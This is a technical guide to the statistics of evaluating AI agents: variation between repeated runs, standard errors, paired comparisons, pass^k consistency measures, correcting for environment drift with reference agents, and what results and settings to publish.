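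Before the test, somebody should read each site's terms of use and exclude the sites that forbid automated visits. If a bot check appears during a run, the agent should stop and the tester should record a block. Pham-Dinh and colleagues never solved CAPTCHAs. After the test, the tester should delete any accounts, reviews or saved baskets that the agent created, and tell the site's owner about anything the tester can't remove.

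## Repeating runs and reporting comparable results

An agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same test, even on a replica that never changes. Testers therefore have to work out how much scores could differ by chance alone before they can tell whether one assistant is better than another or whether an update helped.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | What more runs do |
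|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The test happens to contain many calendar tasks, which suit one agent | Nothing; only more tasks help |
| The model's sampling | The agent words a search differently and finds another page | Average it out |
| Timing of events | An email arrives just before or just after the agent checks | Average it out, if the timing varies between runs |
| State of the environment | A page fails to load, or a shop redesigns its checkout | Average out brief faults, but not lasting changes |
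| The provider's service | The server is busy, or the provider changes the model | Average out busy hours, if the runs cover several days, but not a changed model |
| The judge | The judge accepts an answer once and rejects it the next time | Average out inconsistency, but not bias |

If a judge regularly accepts false claims of success, ten runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

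*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists similar sources of variation and notes that testers rarely measure them. The judge's inconsistency is the easiest to measure, because a tester can score one finished run several times. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test on live websites, scoring one run of 77 tasks five times gave results between 85.5% and 86.3%.

The agent's own inconsistency is usually the larger source of variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, five runs with the same setup gave different results on 16 of 32 test cases, and about 60% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent completed the task. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tested voice agents, found more variation between repeated attempts at one scenario than between scenarios on all nine measures.

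Scores also depend on the tester's machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. More runs on the same machines wouldn't reveal this gap.

### How much identical runs differ

The largest study so far is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

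Setting the temperature to zero didn't make runs repeatable. The model should then always choose its most likely next word, but small rounding differences can change which word that is. These differences arise partly because a busy server processes requests in batches of varying size. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The different wording led to a different first search, and only one of the runs solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026) also used temperature zero, and 11.5% of its 980 web development tasks passed in one run and failed in another with the same setup.

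A temperature of zero can also change what the test measures. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Testers should use the temperature users will have and accept the variation between runs.

These are coding tasks, and there is much less evidence about assistants. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web apps, found the most variation on tasks that span several applications, where an early difference has more time to grow. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a financial research agent that met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria over seven runs, a range of 12 percentage points, though nothing had changed between runs. The developers' automatic process for improving the agent accepted any change that raised its score by one point in a single run.

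Variation between runs matters less when agents' scores are far apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the scores of eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, but the top two agents and the last kept their ranks in every round.

### Error bars

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the one that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, with one run each, it is

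SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 300 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or about 2.8 points. If two agents take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. Their scores must differ by about 8 points (1.96 × 4.0) before a tester can tell them apart at the 95% level.

This standard error covers both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Repeating the test reduces only the part due to runs. The table assumes that each source accounts for half of the variance.

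| Test | SE for similar tasks in general | SE for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 300 tasks, 3 runs | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 300 tasks, 10 runs | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 600 tasks, 1 run | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Doubling the number of tasks improves the general estimate more than running the original 300 ten times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Repeats are more useful when writing new tasks is expensive, or when the tester cares about these particular tasks.

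A common mistake is to count every repeat as a new task. Ten runs of each of 300 tasks would then be treated as 3,000 tasks, giving a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows the effect in simulated data. For 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

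Most of the error bars published for Gaia2 are consistent with treating repeated runs of a scenario as independent attempts. Froger and colleagues report 69.2% ± 2.1 for GPT-5 (high) on Execution. That error bar matches 480 independent attempts, but the split has 160 scenarios, each run three times. For similar tasks, the standard error should generally be between 2.1 and 3.6 points.

The simplest remedy is to average each task's runs first and then calculate the standard error from those averages. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the bootstrap instead. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together, and measures how much the score varies between samples.

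### Running both agents on the same tasks at the same time

In a paired comparison, two agents take the same test. The tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from these differences. A hard set of tasks lowers both agents' scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

The next table shows how many points apart two agents' scores must be for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. It uses the assumptions above and also assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' chances of success on each task.

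| Runs per task | Separate sets of 300 tasks | The same 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Pairing and repetition work best together. Pairing removes much of the variation due to tasks, and most of what remains is variation between runs, which repeating runs can reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, for a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was 11 points with neither method, 8 with pairing alone and 2 to 4 with both.

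Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many benchmarks, with one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. If two agents score around 60% on 300 tasks, the gap between them would need to be about 5.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

In an example with real agents, Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after further training. It scored 53.4% ± 3.3 before and 62.7% ± 3.5 after. If the two scores had been independent, the 9.3-point gain would have fallen just short of significance. The paired standard error was only 1.1 points, so the gain was clear. The two models were closely related, though, and pairing helps less when agents find different tasks hard.

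Running both agents at the same time exposes them to the same changes on the sites and similar server load. The tester should alternate between them task by task and vary which goes first. For tasks with write actions, each agent needs its own copy of the environment.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures assume a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and apply only to the 500 tasks in their study.

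Before seeing the results, testers also have to decide how to combine the runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run afterwards. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs scores on average 1.7 points above the agent's true score, a gap as large as many published improvements.

### Succeeding every time

The single-attempt score, pass@1, doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time or different ones. Two other measures do:

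- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* succeed.

If an agent had a 60% chance of completing every task and its attempts were independent, its pass^3 (the share of tasks it completes in all three attempts) would be about 22% (0.6³). Real agents usually score higher because they find some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. An agent that always completed the same 60% of tasks would have a pass^3 of 60%.

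To estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes, the tester takes the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded, C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The calculation has to be done for each task before averaging. Here is an invented example with five runs per task:

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
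|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **60%** | **47%** | **67%** |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports how much agents with similar average success rates can differ in consistency. It describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs (pass@1) and solved 46.9% of tasks in all 20 runs (pass^20). If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs.

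These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the benchmark raises each task's success rate to the 20th power instead of counting the tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. For GPT-5.2, the benchmark's method gives 11.8%, while counting gives 8.7% (44 tasks).

For an assistant, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is usually more informative than pass@k, which requires only one. Retrying is useful only if somebody can recognise a good attempt and undo the bad ones. Pass@1 is still the best estimate of what happens when a user asks once. A tester who has run each task three times can publish both pass@1 and pass^3 without further runs.

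### Correcting for drift with a reference agent

Pairing isn't possible when somebody tested the older agent months ago. If the environment has changed since then, part of the difference between the scores is drift. A tester can estimate this drift by running the same unchanged reference agent in every round of testing.

| Success, % | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 60 | 54 |
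| New agent | Not tested | 66 |
| Older rival | 63 | Not tested |

The new agent's real gain over the reference agent is 66 − 54 = 12 points, provided that drift affects both agents alike. Using the reference agent's March score would put the gain at only 6 points, but that agent has since lost 6 points without changing, so the test has become harder. If drift affected the older rival equally, it would have scored about 57 in September, 9 points below the new agent.

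The correction also adds noise. With one run of 300 tasks on each date and the run-to-run standard error of 2.0 points used above, the estimated drift of 6 points has a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points. The comparison with the older rival has a wider margin, about ±8 points, because it uses four scores. Running the reference agent five times on each date reduces the margin on the drift to about ±2.5 points.

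Drift often affects agents differently. *DynamicMCPBench* repeated recorded tool calls on live servers, and 33% of the completed calls gave identical results. The share was 90% for developer tools, but 19% to 25% for scholarly and government sources. If the reference agent is good at developer tasks and the new one at research, the reference agent's results will understate the drift the new agent faces. Calculating drift separately for each subject helps, although each estimate then covers fewer tasks.

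The correction can also fail in other ways:

- **Different inputs.** A redesign may confuse an agent that reads screenshots but not one that reads the page's code.
- **Very high or low scores.** A reference agent that completes 3% of the tasks can't lose 6 points.
- **Proportional losses.** If a tenth of the tasks have become impossible, an agent that scored 60 loses 6 points, but one that scored 20 loses only about 2.
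- **A new judge.** *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that two reviewers who scored the same batches of job interviews by an AI agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

A tester can account for a new judge by having it rescore some of the saved March runs. Running two or three reference agents that differ in strength and inputs is a good check on the other problems. If all their scores drop by about the same amount, the correction is more believable.

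### Why a hosted model is a poor reference

A reference agent has to stay the same, and a tester can't be sure it does if the model runs on somebody else's servers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can look healthy while the provider changes the model's weights, the precision of its calculations or the software that runs it.

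*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same between runs if a provider hosts it. The researchers inferred the changes from the models' outputs, and the two providers whose replies they report wouldn't share details.

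The safest reference is an open model that the tester runs on their own machines, with saved copies of the weights, the software that runs them and the scaffold. It will probably be weaker than the best commercial models, so its drift may not match theirs. A tester who has to use a hosted reference can send it a fixed set of prompts before each test and compare the answers with earlier ones, as Leshin and colleagues do. Repeating a whole benchmark instead is expensive. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), one project that did so stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

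### What incomplete reporting hides

Grok-4's scores on Gaia2 are hard to interpret because xAI's servers sometimes returned empty responses. Froger and colleagues say these errors caused high variance but don't report how many runs were affected. The number of runs per scenario is also unclear. The paper describes three, but the error bar on Grok-4's Search score (57.5% ± 3.9) fits 160 attempts, or one run per scenario. Reporting the number of attempts and provider errors next to each score would have resolved both problems.

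If a report doesn't say how many tasks were run, readers also can't tell whether any were left out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that scored 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

Two programs that share a benchmark's name may run different tests. MASEval, a software library for testing agents, includes its own version of Gaia2. The documentation labels this version a beta and warns that nobody has yet validated its results against the original. It covers five of the seven splits, omitting Noise and Agent2Agent, and by default runs each task once. Dropping those two splits alone would raise GPT-5 (high)'s overall score from 42.1% to 48.2%. The documentation also gives conflicting instructions on whether an agent's loop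 should stop when the agent calls the waiting tool, which could affect the Time scores. Before comparing results, a tester should run one agent in both versions and look at the tasks where the results differ.

Costs need to be checked as carefully as scores. On 5 October 2026, Princeton's team added a notice to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard that some costs and token counts were exactly double the correct values because the software had counted the same responses twice. Other rows were correct, and the team had not yet recalculated the figures. The error could reverse a comparison between the leading agent, listed at $171, and another listed at $259. If only the second figure is doubled, that agent cost about $129. The accuracy figures are unaffected, but each comes from a single run on 300 tasks, and the top six are within 4 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to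 chance.

### What to record and publish

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting and temperature |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools, memory between tasks, and limits on steps, tokens and time |
| Environment | Version or snapshot date, starting state, location, and the tester's machines |
| Events and faults | Schedule, notification policy, fault rates, seeds, and how the clock counts thinking time |
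| Tasks | Final wording, number planned, number run, and every exclusion with its reason |
| Runs | Dates and times, runs per task, order of agents, and retries |
| Failures outside the agent | Number of provider errors, blocked sites, crashes and unfinished runs, and how each counted |
| Scoring | Version of the verifier or judge, its instructions, and its error rates on runs that people have labelled |
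| Main result | Pass@1 with a standard error that treats each task's runs as one group |
| Consistency | Pass^k with the value of *k*, and the spread between runs |
| Comparisons | Differences on the same tasks, with their standard error |
| Drift | The reference agent's set-up and its score on each date |
| Cost and speed | Tokens, price, caching discounts, and typical and slowest reply times |
| Files | Results for every task and run, trajectories, saved pages and final states, with private data removed |
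| Corrections | A dated list of errors found later and the results they affect |
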